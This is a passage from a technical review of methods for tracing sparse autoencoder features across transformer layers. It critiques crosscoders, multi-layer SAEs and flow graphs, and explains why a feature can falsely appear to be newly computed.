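A simpler substitute skips the matching and passes on the earlier SAE's reconstruction of $x^{(t)}$, decoded with that SAE's own directions, as if it were the next layer's stream. From the middle layers on, this works about as well as the matched features, and in the lower layers it works better. Balagansky and colleagues also tried five levels of sparsity at layers 20 and 21, where the matched features increased the model's prediction error more than the plain reconstruction did.

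So the test mainly shows that one layer changes the residual stream little, which one can measure without matching any features. The matches pass a minimal check, because random matches would have scrambled the vector. But the test gives no evidence that the matches capture anything the layer did.

In a variant, Balagansky and colleagues switched only the closest matches to the new directions and kept the old directions for the other features. The approximation was generally better when they switched only very close matches. They take this as a sign that a small distance between weights indicates similar meaning. But switching fewer features also keeps more of the old reconstruction, and switching none makes the procedure identical to the simpler substitute except for a bias term.

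A more demanding test would ask whether the matches help to predict the change from one layer to the next. *ReSAE* (2026) describes a way to isolate something like this change. It fits a linear map $A$ and a constant $c$ that predict a later layer's vector from an earlier one, and trains the later SAE only on what remains:

$$r = x^{\text{later}} - \big(A\, x^{\text{earlier}} + c\big)$$

The dictionary is meant to contain only newly introduced information. But the map removes everything the earlier vector predicts linearly, including content that the layer rotated or rebuilt. If attention always removes $5f$ and the MLP always restores it, the earlier amount of $f$ perfectly predicts the later amount, so the rebuilt feature disappears from the remainder just as it would if the layer had left it unchanged.

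### Crosscoders and the life span of a feature

Instead of matching separate dictionaries afterwards, one can train a single dictionary for many layers at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed the *crosscoder*, which computes one list of feature activations from all the layers together and uses it to reconstruct each of them:

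$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_{\text{enc}}^{(l)} x^{(l)} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{(l)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(l)} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^{(l)}$$

Each feature has a separate decoder vector in every layer. The training penalty grows with the total length of these vectors, so a feature's vector tends to shrink in layers where it contributes little to the reconstruction. Plotting the lengths by layer shows roughly where the feature appears, peaks and fades.

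Using one crosscoder instead of a separate SAE for each layer avoids a lot of duplication. Suppose features 1 and 2 are present in five layers, and the model combines them into a third feature that is present in the last three. Separate SAEs would list 13 features, most of them copies of features that persist from earlier layers, whereas an ideal crosscoder would list three. Lindsey and colleagues found that, in an 18-layer model, a crosscoder had a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of features, so the layers share a good deal of structure.

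Most of the crosscoder's features peaked in one layer and declined on either side, sometimes suddenly but often gradually. Many had substantial decoder vectors in most layers. The vectors' directions were much more stable than expected by chance, but they drifted considerably, even in layers where the vectors stayed long. One feature lasted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly.

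Lindsey and colleagues conclude that these features are "not simply passively relayed via residual connections". The inference is reasonable because content that no block modifies can't change direction. But it depends on the crosscoder having grouped the right content together, since a single feature could also combine things that merely occur together.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP and on the MLP's output. Many features had decoder vectors in both places, which suggests that the MLP writes something for features that are already in the stream. The two vectors for each of these features pointed in only weakly related directions. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs relay many features without nonlinear change but in a different direction. If so, what looks like one persisting feature may be partly the old content and partly a new, rotated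 copy. The researchers describe this work as preliminary, comparable to results shown at a lab meeting.

In their survey, Barez and colleagues cite the crosscoder work as suggesting that certain features are represented consistently across layers "rather than being recomputed at each layer". A crosscoder trained on the residual stream can support the claim that features are represented consistently, but it can't rule out recomputation, because the vectors it is trained on look the same whether a layer kept the feature or rebuilt it. If anything, the drift in the features' directions suggests that layers do some active rewriting.

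A crosscoder also gives each feature a single activation per token, shared across all layers. Suppose the model recognises one place name by layer 3 but needs context to recognise another, which it does only at layer 9. A single crosscoder feature for place names, with decoder vectors from layer 3 on, would write to layers 3 to 8 on both tokens, although the model hasn't yet recognised the second name at those layers. The life span therefore describes the feature's average use over the training text and may be wrong for a particular token. In the basic design the encoder also reads every layer, so information from layer 15 can activate a feature that then helps to reconstruct layer 3. Lindsey and colleagues tried a version in which each feature reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. This removes the backward influence but keeps the single activation.

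### Where a crosscoder reads its features

Long decoder vectors in many layers don't mean that a feature's activation depends on all those layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured the two things separately, with crosscoders trained on eight middle layers of several models. For each feature they computed

$$c = \frac{\sum_l s_l}{\max_l s_l}$$

which ranges from 1, if everything is in one layer, to 8, if all the layers count equally. In one version, $s_l$ is the length of the feature's decoder vector in layer $l$. In the other, it is the average relative change in the feature's activation when layer $l$ is set to zero in the crosscoder's input. If removing one layer changes the activation by 80% and removing any of the other seven changes it by 10%, the second version gives 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9.

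In Pythia-410M, the average feature spans more than seven of the eight layers when measured by decoder lengths, but only about two when measured by changes in activation. A typical feature's activation therefore depends mainly on one or two of the layers it spans.

Demou and colleagues regard this as a failure to find features that span several layers, but perfect persistence could produce the same result. If eight layers all contain the same information, the encoder needs to read only one. They give the example of a digit feature, from a model trained with their improved method, that scores 1.0 for activation and 5.8 for decoder length. The embedding already contains information about whether a token is a digit, and that information may well remain in the residual stream, so the low activation score doesn't necessarily mean that it exists in only one layer.

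Their remedy builds the weights for all the layers from a small set of shared components and, during training, randomly hides each layer from the encoder with a probability of 5%. A feature that reads from a single layer fails whenever that layer is hidden, so training favours features that read from several. Together, the two changes roughly doubled the average score for activation, but the shared components alone did not increase it.

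The new features were often more meaningful, and one that responds to US states and cities had an activation score of 6.9. But the score rises with the probability of hiding a layer, so part of the spread across layers comes from the training method. The score is evidence that several layers contain usable information about the feature, though no crosscoder score establishes how many layers the feature spans in the model itself.

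### Multi-layer SAEs and single tokens

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) made the opposite choice about what the layers share. They trained one ordinary SAE on residual-stream vectors from every layer, treating each vector as a separate example. A feature therefore has the same encoder and decoder directions in every layer, but it can be active in one layer and inactive in the next.

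| Method | Feature's direction | Feature's activation on a token |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | Learned separately in each layer | Separate in each layer |
| Crosscoder | Can change from layer to layer | One value for all layers |
| Multi-layer SAE | The same in all layers | Separate in each layer |

Lawson and colleagues considered using a single list of feature activations for all layers at a given position, but rejected it because it would hide how the representation changes. Early layers probably represent mostly the token itself, while later layers may represent more complex properties of the context. They assume instead that a direction means the same thing in every layer. If the model rotates a feature's direction between layers, a multi-layer SAE may split that feature into several.

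"Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs" reports that most features were active in several layers over 10 million tokens, but in only one layer on a single prompt. The researchers had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. To measure the difference, they treated a feature's activations on a token as a distribution over layers and calculated its variance.

Suppose one feature is active only in layer 3 on one token and only in layer 9 on another, while a second feature is equally active in layers 3 to 9 on both tokens. The first feature's layer variance is 0 for each token but 9 when the tokens are pooled. The second feature's variance is 4 whether or not the tokens are pooled. Both would count as multi-layer features in the pooled data, but only the second persists across layers on the same token.

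The Pythia results look more like the first feature. Pooled over tokens, the variance for a typical feature was 54% to 88% of the variance for all features together. The variance for a single token was only about 1% to 10% of the pooled variance for the same feature. A direction can therefore be used at many layers across a body of text but only in a narrow range of layers on any one token. Flow graphs built from decoder directions also pool over all tokens, so showing that a feature persisted on a particular token requires its activations on that token.

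Content may last through more layers of the model than its SAE feature is active. Lawson and colleagues used a TopK SAE with 32 active features, so an unchanged feature can drop out of the top 32 when others grow stronger. They also rescaled each vector before encoding it, so a component of constant size shrinks in the SAE's input as the rest of the residual stream grows.

Rotation could be another cause. The test for this used the tuned lens, a set of learned linear maps that translate each layer's vectors into a form closer to the last layer's. With these maps, a feature's activity on a single token spread over somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern remained. The maps are trained to predict the model's output, so they may not undo rotations of content that only intermediate layers use.

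## How features are classed as new and assigned to a block

If a feature has no close match in the previous layer's residual stream, the current layer's attention or MLP block may have created it. Laptev and colleagues therefore compare each feature with those in the earlier stream and in the outputs of both blocks. If a feature closely resembles an MLP feature but nothing in the earlier stream, the natural guess is that the MLP produced it.

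### Three scores and four classes

The procedure starts with one feature from the residual stream after a layer, with decoder direction $d$. Laptev and colleagues compare $d$ with every decoder direction in three other dictionaries: the previous residual stream ($R$), the MLP output ($M$) and the attention output ($A$). They keep the highest cosine from each:

$$s^{(R)} = \max_j \cos\big(d, d_j^{R}\big), \qquad s^{(M)} = \max_j \cos\big(d, d_j^{M}\big), \qquad s^{(A)} = \max_j \cos\big(d, d_j^{A}\big)$$

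The three scores put the feature in one of four classes. The example scores in the last column are invented.

| Class | $s^{(R)}$ | $s^{(M)}$ and $s^{(A)}$ | Suggested origin | Example ($R$, $M$, $A$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over | High | Both low | It was already in the stream | 0.92, 0.15, 0.12 |
| Processed | High | At least one high | A block modified existing content | 0.80, 0.65, 0.12 |
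| Newborn | Low | At least one high | A block created it | 0.20, 0.85, 0.12 |
| Unexplained | Low | Both low | Similarity gives no answer | 0.20, 0.15, 0.12 |

Laptev and colleagues hedge most of these readings with "likely" or "may". They don't give the thresholds that separate high scores from low ones in each layer, so a feature with a residual score of 0.45 and a high MLP score could be classed as processed under one threshold and newborn under another.

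The search runs backward, from a feature to its possible sources. A forward search would start from features in the earlier layer, so it is less useful for finding new features, which have no predecessor there.

Laptev and colleagues expect high block scores to reveal where a block adds or removes features, but taking the highest cosine misses MLP features that cancel $d$. Such a feature writes along roughly $-d$, so its cosine with $d$ is near −1. If the MLP halves a feature already in the stream, the scores can look the same as if the MLP had done nothing.

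### Checking the scores on text

To test the scores, Laptev and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on web text, short children's stories, mathematical writing and Python code. They picked five random tokens from each of 250 samples per dataset, 5,000 tokens in all. For every residual feature at every layer that was active on one of these tokens, they checked which of its three best matches were also active.

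Each active feature falls into one of eight groups, depending on which of its three matches are also active. A feature is "From MLP" if only its MLP match is active, "From RES & MLP" if only its matches in the earlier stream and the MLP output are active, and so on for the other combinations. If none of the three matches is active, the feature is "From nowhere".

Laptev and colleagues suspect that the groups with an active block match but no active residual match contain mainly newborn features, and that groups combining the two contain mainly processed ones. But a feature's weights fix its class, while its group depends on the token. Suppose a text mentions Estonia and attention later copies this information to the word "there". If the SAEs represent it with similar directions throughout, the Estonia feature has high residual and attention scores and is classed as processed. But at "there",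 only the attention match is active, so the feature falls in the "From ATT" group and looks newborn, even though the model already represented it at an earlier position.

The experiment found that features move between groups. A feature that was "From ATT" on one token had a 0.45 probability of appearing in "From RES & ATT" elsewhere. Copying by attention would produce this pattern, but other causes could too. Laptev and colleagues conclude that one would need to estimate each feature's most probable groups. A flow graph doesn't do this, because it gives each feature one fixed set of links.

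The largest group was "From nowhere", the features for which the procedure found no source. Laptev and colleagues suggest that some features fire sporadically or that the matching is wrong. Some of these features may also have had only poor matches, and there is little reason to expect a feature matched at a cosine similarity of 0.15 to fire on the same tokens.

Groups with an active attention match were rare on Gemma. Attention features were clearly common on Llama Scope, a set of SAEs that another group trained on the larger model Llama 3.1 8B. In their main text, Laptev and colleagues see a slight similarity between the two models and suggest that attention features are rare in both. In an appendix, they say instead that their attention SAEs for Gemma may not have been trained well enough, and that they expect the Llama results to be more accurate. The second explanation fits the difference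 between the models much better. It also implies that the share of features assigned to attention can depend heavily on the quality of the attention SAEs.

For each pair of groups, in every dataset and layer, Laptev and colleagues tested whether one group's scores tended to be higher than the other's. "From MLP" and "From MLP & ATT" differed significantly in their attention scores in 100% of these tests, as expected if a high attention score makes the attention match more likely to fire. But they also differed in their MLP scores in 72% of the tests and in their residual scores in 67%, even though the MLP match is active in both groups and the residual match is active in neither. A significant difference is therefore fairly easy to obtain.

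The test therefore shows only that features with similar decoder directions tend to be active on the same tokens. It had no independent record of which features a block had created, so it couldn't measure how often the label "newborn" was correct. An MLP feature may fire together with a residual feature because the MLP produced the residual feature, or because the MLP responded to content already in the residual stream and added a little more of it.

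### Whether the block wrote the feature

On any token, we can measure how much each block wrote along a feature's direction from the terms of the sum $d \cdot x^{(l)} + d \cdot a^{(l)} + d \cdot m^{(l)}$ in the first section. Suppose a feature has a residual score of 0.20 and an MLP score of 0.85, which would make it newborn and assign it to the MLP. The amounts along $d$ on three tokens might be as follows.

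| Amount along $d$ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the stream | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Written by attention | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Written by the MLP | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| In the stream after the layer | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The MLP produced the feature only on the first token. On the second, nearly all of the feature's content was already in the residual stream, even though the earlier dictionary had no single feature for it (the next section explains how this can happen). On the third, attention supplied the content. The scores are the same for all three because they don't depend on the token.

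The opposite mistake is also possible. If ten MLP features are each active at strength 4, and each has a unit-length decoder direction with a cosine of 0.3 to $d$, together they write 10 × 4 × 0.3 = 12 units along $d$, but the MLP score is still only 0.3. If that counts as low, the feature is classed as unexplained even though the MLP wrote all of it.

Droste and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often the guess is right for MLPs. When they removed MLP features from Pythia-160M, the effect was strong in 70.2% of cases with a cosine of at least 0.7, compared with 14.5% of all the candidates they tested. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 reduced the share only slightly, to 66.2%.

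In Gemma 3 4B, the top 30,000 candidates ranked by the cosine between the MLP feature and the later feature included 68.2% of the known strong effects. Ranking by the cosine between the earlier residual feature and the later feature recovered only 13.8%. So a high MLP cosine is a good reason to look at that MLP feature first.

The experiment supports flow graphs less than it appears from these numbers, because Droste and colleagues measured effects only on tokens where the MLP feature was active, while a flow graph shows the link whether or not the feature fires. They also counted an effect as strong in either direction, so the MLP feature may have suppressed the later one in some of these cases. They hypothesise that a high cosine means a new feature was created, but the cosine would also be high if the MLP strengthened existing content. Telling the two apart also requires knowing how much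 of the feature was in the stream before the MLP ran. They did not test attention.

### The particle-physics flow graph

The most detailed flow graph that Laptev and colleagues describe starts from a feature in layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B that responds to particle physics and the Standard Model, the field's main theory. They trace the feature back to layer 0 and forward to layer 25, keeping MLP features above a threshold of 0.25. The table shows some of the steps, with the automatic descriptions shortened.

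| Layer | Residual feature | MLP feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neglect or care in family relationships | Quotation marks and dialogue |
| 1 | Metaphor, and scientific terms for variables | Astronomical phenomena |
| 2 | Numbers from surveys and observations | None |
| 4 | Particle physics | None |
| 6 | Dark matter detection | None |
| 7 | Particle-physics measurements | Datasets and classification |
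| 16 | Metrics in particle-physics experiments | None |
| 17 | Gauge bosons, the particles that carry forces | Gauge theories |
| 24 | Particle physics and the Standard Model | Theoretical physics |

Laptev and colleagues focus most on the steps at layers 7 and 17. At layer 7, the residual feature has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the MLP feature for datasets and 0.30 with the earlier feature for dark matter. At layer 17, the feature for gauge bosons has a cosine similarity of 0.79 with the MLP feature for gauge theories and 0.48 with its predecessor. They hypothesise that in both layers the MLP added meaning to what was already there, and they class both features as processed.

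This is a plausible account of layer 17. The square of a cosine gives the share of a direction's squared length that lies along another direction, so the MLP feature covers 62% of the gauge boson feature and the earlier residual feature covers 23%. The account is much less convincing for layer 7, where the figures are 67% and 9%. Under the definitions, such a small share from the earlier residual feature suggests a newborn feature, unless a cosine of 0.30 counts as high. It is also strange that a feature described as particle-physics measurements is closest to one about datasets. At least one of the two descriptions may be too narrow.

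Laptev and colleagues used a residual threshold of 0.5 for another set of flow graphs. That threshold would cut this graph at layer 17, because 0.48 falls just below it. With a threshold of 0.4 the graph would reach back to layer 7, and with 0.25 it would reach back further. The layer in which the feature was "born" therefore depends largely on the threshold.

A feature that first appears at one layer may have been formed by several, in which case it can't be assigned to a single block. Suppose five successive MLPs each write 2 units along the same direction, so that the residual stream contains 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 10 units. An SAE feature with a threshold of 5 first fires after the third MLP. If we compared only neighbouring layers, we would attribute the feature to that MLP, although it wrote only a third of the 6 units then in the stream. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026),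 a review of the field, distinguishes features that persist from features that several layers form together. It notes that the long, drifting decoder vectors in crosscoders are consistent with gradual formation, but also with a feature that one early layer forms and later layers amplify. Demou and colleagues likewise describe features that several MLPs build in parallel.

The first links in the graph are hard to believe, since they make a feature about neglect or care in families an ancestor of one about the Standard Model. Layer 0 comes so early that its features mostly respond to particular words. A topic feature that draws on many words need not resemble the feature for any one of them, so a physics feature may not match the features for words such as "quark" or "boson". Because the search has to return a feature at every layer, a graph that always runs back to layer 0 will include whichever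 feature is closest, even if the match is poor. Laptev and colleagues describe layers 1 to 6 as being mainly about experiments and abstract particle physics, which fits layers 4 and 6 much better than layer 1.

### London and fashion

Laptev and colleagues also built a flow graph that seems to explain a surprising result from steering, in which researchers add a feature's direction to the stream while the model writes. In 2024, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy steered Gemma 2 2B with a layer-12 feature described as mentions of London. When they added it very strongly, the model wrote about fashion, design and exhibitions. The flow graph built from this feature has fashion-related features in its first half, and Laptev and colleagues conclude that the London feature contains the meanings of its "evolutionary predecessors".

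However, Laptev and colleagues already knew about the fashion texts when they read the graph. A graph through 26 layers has at least 26 descriptions, so it is easy to find some connection to a known outcome. For example, they relate the conference features in layers 17 and 18 to the shows and exhibitions, but these features would have fitted texts about diplomacy or science just as well.

The researchers interpret their wedding graph with the same flexibility. Its early features concern official meetings and agreements, which they connect to weddings because a marriage is an official procedure.

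The mechanism also has a problem, because adding a direction at layer 12 can only affect what the model computes from that layer on. The early fashion features therefore don't carry the effect of the steering to the next word. The explanation works only if the London direction itself contains some fashion content, which one could test by taking its dot product with the early fashion directions. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to associate London with fashion from its training text, and that its later layers use this association.

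A fair test would have people use flow graphs to predict the results of steering before anyone runs the experiment. The same people would make predictions from the graphs of unrelated features. If the right graphs led to clearly better predictions, that would be good evidence that the histories contain real information. The London example is at best a reason to run this test.

### Counting new features by depth

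A reliable way to class features as new could also show where in a model most of them arise. The two main counts of new features by layer show opposite trends. Balcells and colleagues say that a feature appears if no feature in the previous layer has a Pearson correlation of at least 0.95 with it, and that it disappears if none in the next layer does. In GPT-2 small, more than half of the features appear and disappear at each layer, and the share rises to 80% in the later layers, or nearly 20,000 of the 24,576 features in each dictionary. Balcells and colleagues suggest that early layers may build up features that the model uses later and then drops.

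Laptev and colleagues infer that the later layers of Gemma 2 2B form fewer new features. The "From MLP" group has a bump around layer 18 and then shrinks, while the "From RES" group grows from about layer 16. "From RES" also grows in the later layers of Llama, which is some evidence that the pattern isn't specific to Gemma.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Balcells and colleagues count every feature without a close predecessor, while Laptev and colleagues count only the "From MLP" group, which leaves out features whose MLP match is inactive. A Gemma feature in the "From nowhere" group might well be new by the criterion used for GPT-2 small, but it isn't counted in "From MLP".

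Balcells and colleagues count each feature in the dictionary once, while Laptev and colleagues count a feature each time it is active on a sampled token. Suppose 20 features in a dictionary persist from the previous layer and are each active on half of all tokens, while the other 80 are new and are each active on 1% of tokens. New features would make up 80% of the total by the first method and about 7% by the second.

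| | Persisting features | New features | Share that is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dictionary | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| Active on an average token | 10 | 0.8 | 7% |

Although both shares describe the same layer, the first can rise with depth while the second falls if the new features in later layers are mostly rare. The second share also depends on the text, and Laptev and colleagues found that their datasets differed in the later layers.

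The choice of measure may contribute to the difference between the trends. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular words, and those in later layers to more abstract properties. High Pearson thresholds favour simple features, so a fixed threshold of 0.95 could make more features look new in later layers only because they are more complex. Decoder cosine may have the opposite bias. The residual stream grows with depth, so a vector of ordinary length changes its direction less when a late block writes it. This could make late-layer features appear to match features in the earlier stream more closely.

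The models also differ in depth. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and Gemma 2 2B has 26, so one GPT-2 layer covers about the same fraction of the model as two Gemma layers. If half the features changed in each GPT-2 layer, the same total change spread over 26 layers would be only about 27% per layer. This could explain why one model has more new features per layer than the other, but not why the trends go in opposite directions.

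Comparing neighbouring layers can also count a returning feature as new. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) applied SAEs from a few selected layers of a language model to its other layers. The features of the SAEs from layers 0 and 2 were strongly active at first, faded in the middle of the model and partly came back near the end. The Balcells count would include such a feature twice, and its second appearance would add to the high figure for late layers. The features may only appear to fade, though, because these SAEs were never fitted to the middle layers and may respond weakly there for that reason alone.

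No one has yet run both counts on the same model to settle the disagreement. The closest comparison is in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, for which Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer that takes a cell's active genes as input instead of words. By decoder similarity, only 2% to 3% of features had a match in the neighbouring layer, so almost every feature would count as new in every layer. But when Kendiukhov compared layers five or six apart by how often their features fire together, at least 97.4% of features had a partner.

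The second standard is very lenient, accepting any pair that fires together more than eight times as often as chance would predict. Each SAE keeps 32 of its 4,608 features active, so an average feature fires on 0.7% of positions. Two average features would pass if the later one fired on only 5.6% of the positions where the earlier one did, and each feature has thousands of possible partners. Most of the best partners far exceeded this threshold, at around 100 times chance on average. But firing together this often doesn't make two features the same, and Kendiukhov treats these pairs as connections between different features.

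He concludes that the model's biological content lies in "features rebuilt at every layer". The low match rate can't establish this, since separately trained SAEs can fail to match even on identical activations. Trends with depth can also differ between models, even with the same kind of SAE and the same measure. In scGPT, his second model, the share of earlier features with a downstream partner fell from 95.7% near the start of the model to 62.9% near the end, while in Geneformer it stayed above 97% throughout.

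## Why a feature can look new without having been computed

To treat an unmatched feature as new, one has to assume that the previous layer's dictionary would have listed it if it had been there. For a later feature with decoder direction $d$, the previous layer's SAE splits the amount along $d$ as follows:

$$d \cdot x^{(l)} = d \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j f_j\big(x^{(l)}\big)\,(d \cdot d_j) + d \cdot \varepsilon^{(l)}$$

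where $\varepsilon^{(l)}$ is the reconstruction error. A match requires a single $d_j$ that points nearly the same way as $d$. But the sum can be large even if no $d_j$ does, and so can the error term. Suppose the stream already contains 9 units along $d$. Four features, each active at strength 5 and with a cosine of 0.3 to $d$, could supply 6 of them, and the error could contain the other 3. The best match then has a cosine of only 0.3, and the feature looks new although nearly all of its content was already there.

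### Splitting

A larger or sparser SAE often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found strong evidence of splitting in the Gemma Scope SAEs by using a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from only $k$ SAE features whether a token started with a given letter. Adding a second feature hardly improved the probe's score for N but raised it sharply for L, which suggests that the SAE had divided "starts with L" between two features. The paper counted a split whenever one extra feature raised the score by more than a set threshold, and found more splits in sparser SAEs.

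If one layer's SAE splits a concept and the previous layer's SAE doesn't, the narrower features can look new. Suppose the earlier layer has a feature for days of the week that fires on 700 tokens, and the later layer has one feature for weekdays that fires on 500 of them and one for weekends that fires on the other 200. If all the firings are equally strong and the text is long, the weekday and weekend features have correlations of about 0.85 and 0.53 with the days-of-the-week feature. With a threshold of 0.95, both count as new, even if the layer did nothing to the model's representation of days.

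Adding the two narrow features' activations would reveal this, because the sum would correlate almost perfectly with the broad feature. The layer might still have computed the distinction between weekdays and weekends. To test this, one can train a probe on the earlier residual stream. If the probe can already distinguish Saturday from Tuesday, the distinction isn't new either.

### Absorption

In feature absorption, a general feature stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific feature also represents the general information on those inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of an SAE with one feature for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". Both should fire on "lion", but the SAE can use one fewer active feature if the lion feature also writes the L direction.

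Let $(1, 0)$ be the direction for "starts with L" and $(0, 1)$ the direction for everything else about lions, so that the token "lion" gives $x = (1, 1)$. An SAE whose decoder directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ needs both features to reconstruct $x$. If the lion feature's decoder direction is $(0.71, 0.71)$ instead, that feature can reconstruct $x$ alone. The L feature then has to be inactive on "lion", which an encoder direction of $(1, -1)$ achieves because it gives 0 on "lion" and 1 on other L words.

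Suppose the earlier SAE has absorbed the L direction in this way and the later one hasn't. The two L features have identical decoder directions, so cosine matching links them. But only the later one fires on "lion", so it looks as if the layer has just computed the first letter. If "lion" makes up 200 of 1,000 L tokens in a long text, the two L features have a correlation of about 0.89, which is below a threshold of 0.95. The two lion features have a cosine of 0.71, just above a threshold of 0.7. That cosine would drop to 0.45 if the L component of "lion" were twice as large.

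*A is for Absorption* reports higher absorption rates in wider and sparser SAEs, so the risk is greater when neighbouring SAEs differ in width or sparsity. Here too, a probe on the earlier residual stream is the best check. If it detects the L in "lion", the information was already there and only the SAE's general feature failed to activate.

### Dictionary size

An SAE has a limited number of features, and a larger one trained on the same layer will contain some that a smaller one lacks. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tested this at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B using two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features. It added each feature of the larger SAE to the smaller one and measured how the reconstruction changed. Features whose highest cosine similarity to any feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.4 tended to improve the reconstruction, while those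 with closer matches tended to make it worse because they repeated what was already there.

The low-cosine features therefore contained information that the smaller SAE had missed. If the two SAEs had come from neighbouring layers, these features would have looked new. Using dictionaries of equal size doesn't remove the problem, because a concept that barely fits into one layer's dictionary may not fit into the next layer's. To check whether a feature is new, researchers can search for it in a larger dictionary for the earlier layer.

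But wider dictionaries trained separately also have a smaller share of their features in common. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets their starting weights. It matched 91.8% of features between SAEs with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. The largest SAEs also had twice as many active features, which may explain part of the drop.

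### Random seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They matched features between the two SAEs, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

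Absorption is probably not the main cause. Paulo and Belrose note that SAEs with more active features should have less absorption, yet the features they learn overlap less between seeds.

Many of the features that only one SAE found had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was a good guide to when it fired. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. A convincing description is therefore no evidence that a layer has computed something new. It isn't even evidence that the model has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs can produce features with plausible descriptions from a transformer with random weights.

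Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found the same with a randomly initialised GPT-2, but far fewer features recurred from seed to seed than in the trained model, which gives a way to tell the two cases apart. For their main experiment, they trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of the trained GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature whose decoder cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features had matches in either nearly all of them or nearly none. They call a feature stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%.

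The unstable features matter less to the model's predictions and fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tend to respond to the surface form of words. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of their descriptions and 11.3% of those for stable features. Longer training reduces instability only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

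These features are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs span nearly the same part of the space, even though the individual directions differ. Suppose one SAE covers a four-dimensional region with four perpendicular directions, and another covers it with

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1), \quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1), \quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1), \quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

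Every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no feature matches at 0.7, but both sets span the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true directions lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, while a typical feature from the plane recurred in only about a quarter of the runs. They don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model. Where it does, checking how much of a feature's direction lies in the span of a small group of related earlier features can show that the feature only looks new. The group has to be small because the whole dictionary spans almost every direction.

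Gerasimov and colleagues also matched features between neighbouring layers of GPT-2. Stable features were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in the next layer. Whether a feature seems to persist therefore depends partly on whether an autoencoder trained with a different seed would also have learned it.

Seed dependence doesn't explain every pattern. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10. If instability were the main reason features look new, later layers should have fewer new features, but Balcells and colleagues counted more.

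### Unequal sparsity

Neighbouring SAEs can also differ in how many features they use per token. If the earlier SAE uses fewer, it has to leave out some of the weaker content or combine it with other features. When the later SAE has a separate feature for that content, the feature looks new.

The SAEs that Balagansky and colleagues used for Gemma 2 2B differ most in the early layers, where their matching failed.

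| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average active features | 102 | 108 | 141 | 59 | 125 | 68 |

The average number of active features per token rises from 59 at layer 3 to 125 at layer 4. Whatever the model did between those layers, one-to-one matching must leave at least 66 of the 125 features without an active partner at layer 3 on an average token.

To test this explanation, Balagansky and colleagues repeated the matching with the Gemma Scope SAEs whose sparsity was most similar across layers. The matched features then explained clearly more of the variance in the next layer's vectors. Balagansky and colleagues don't report whether the descriptions of the matched features also agreed more often, so the better reconstruction may not mean better matches.

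Sparsity can't be the whole explanation either. The average stays between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24, yet the share of matches with the same meaning stays near zero until about layer 10. Something else must be wrong in layers 5 to 9, perhaps the descriptions.

The level of sparsity may matter as well as the difference in sparsity. At layers 20 and 21, the matched features explained the most variance with about 70 active features. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that matching them all correctly becomes harder with more than 100. Since Gemma Scope offers several levels of sparsity for each layer, researchers can compare a supposedly new feature with all of the earlier layer's SAEs. If the feature has a match in one of them, its absence from the others is weak evidence that the model computed it later.

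### Information in the reconstruction error

An SAE may also miss a feature altogether and leave its content in the reconstruction error. Balcells and colleagues tested this for features that seemed to disappear from GPT-2 small. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and picked out the moments when a feature reached at least 10% of its maximum activation. They then calculated how much of the next layer's error lay along that feature's decoder direction:

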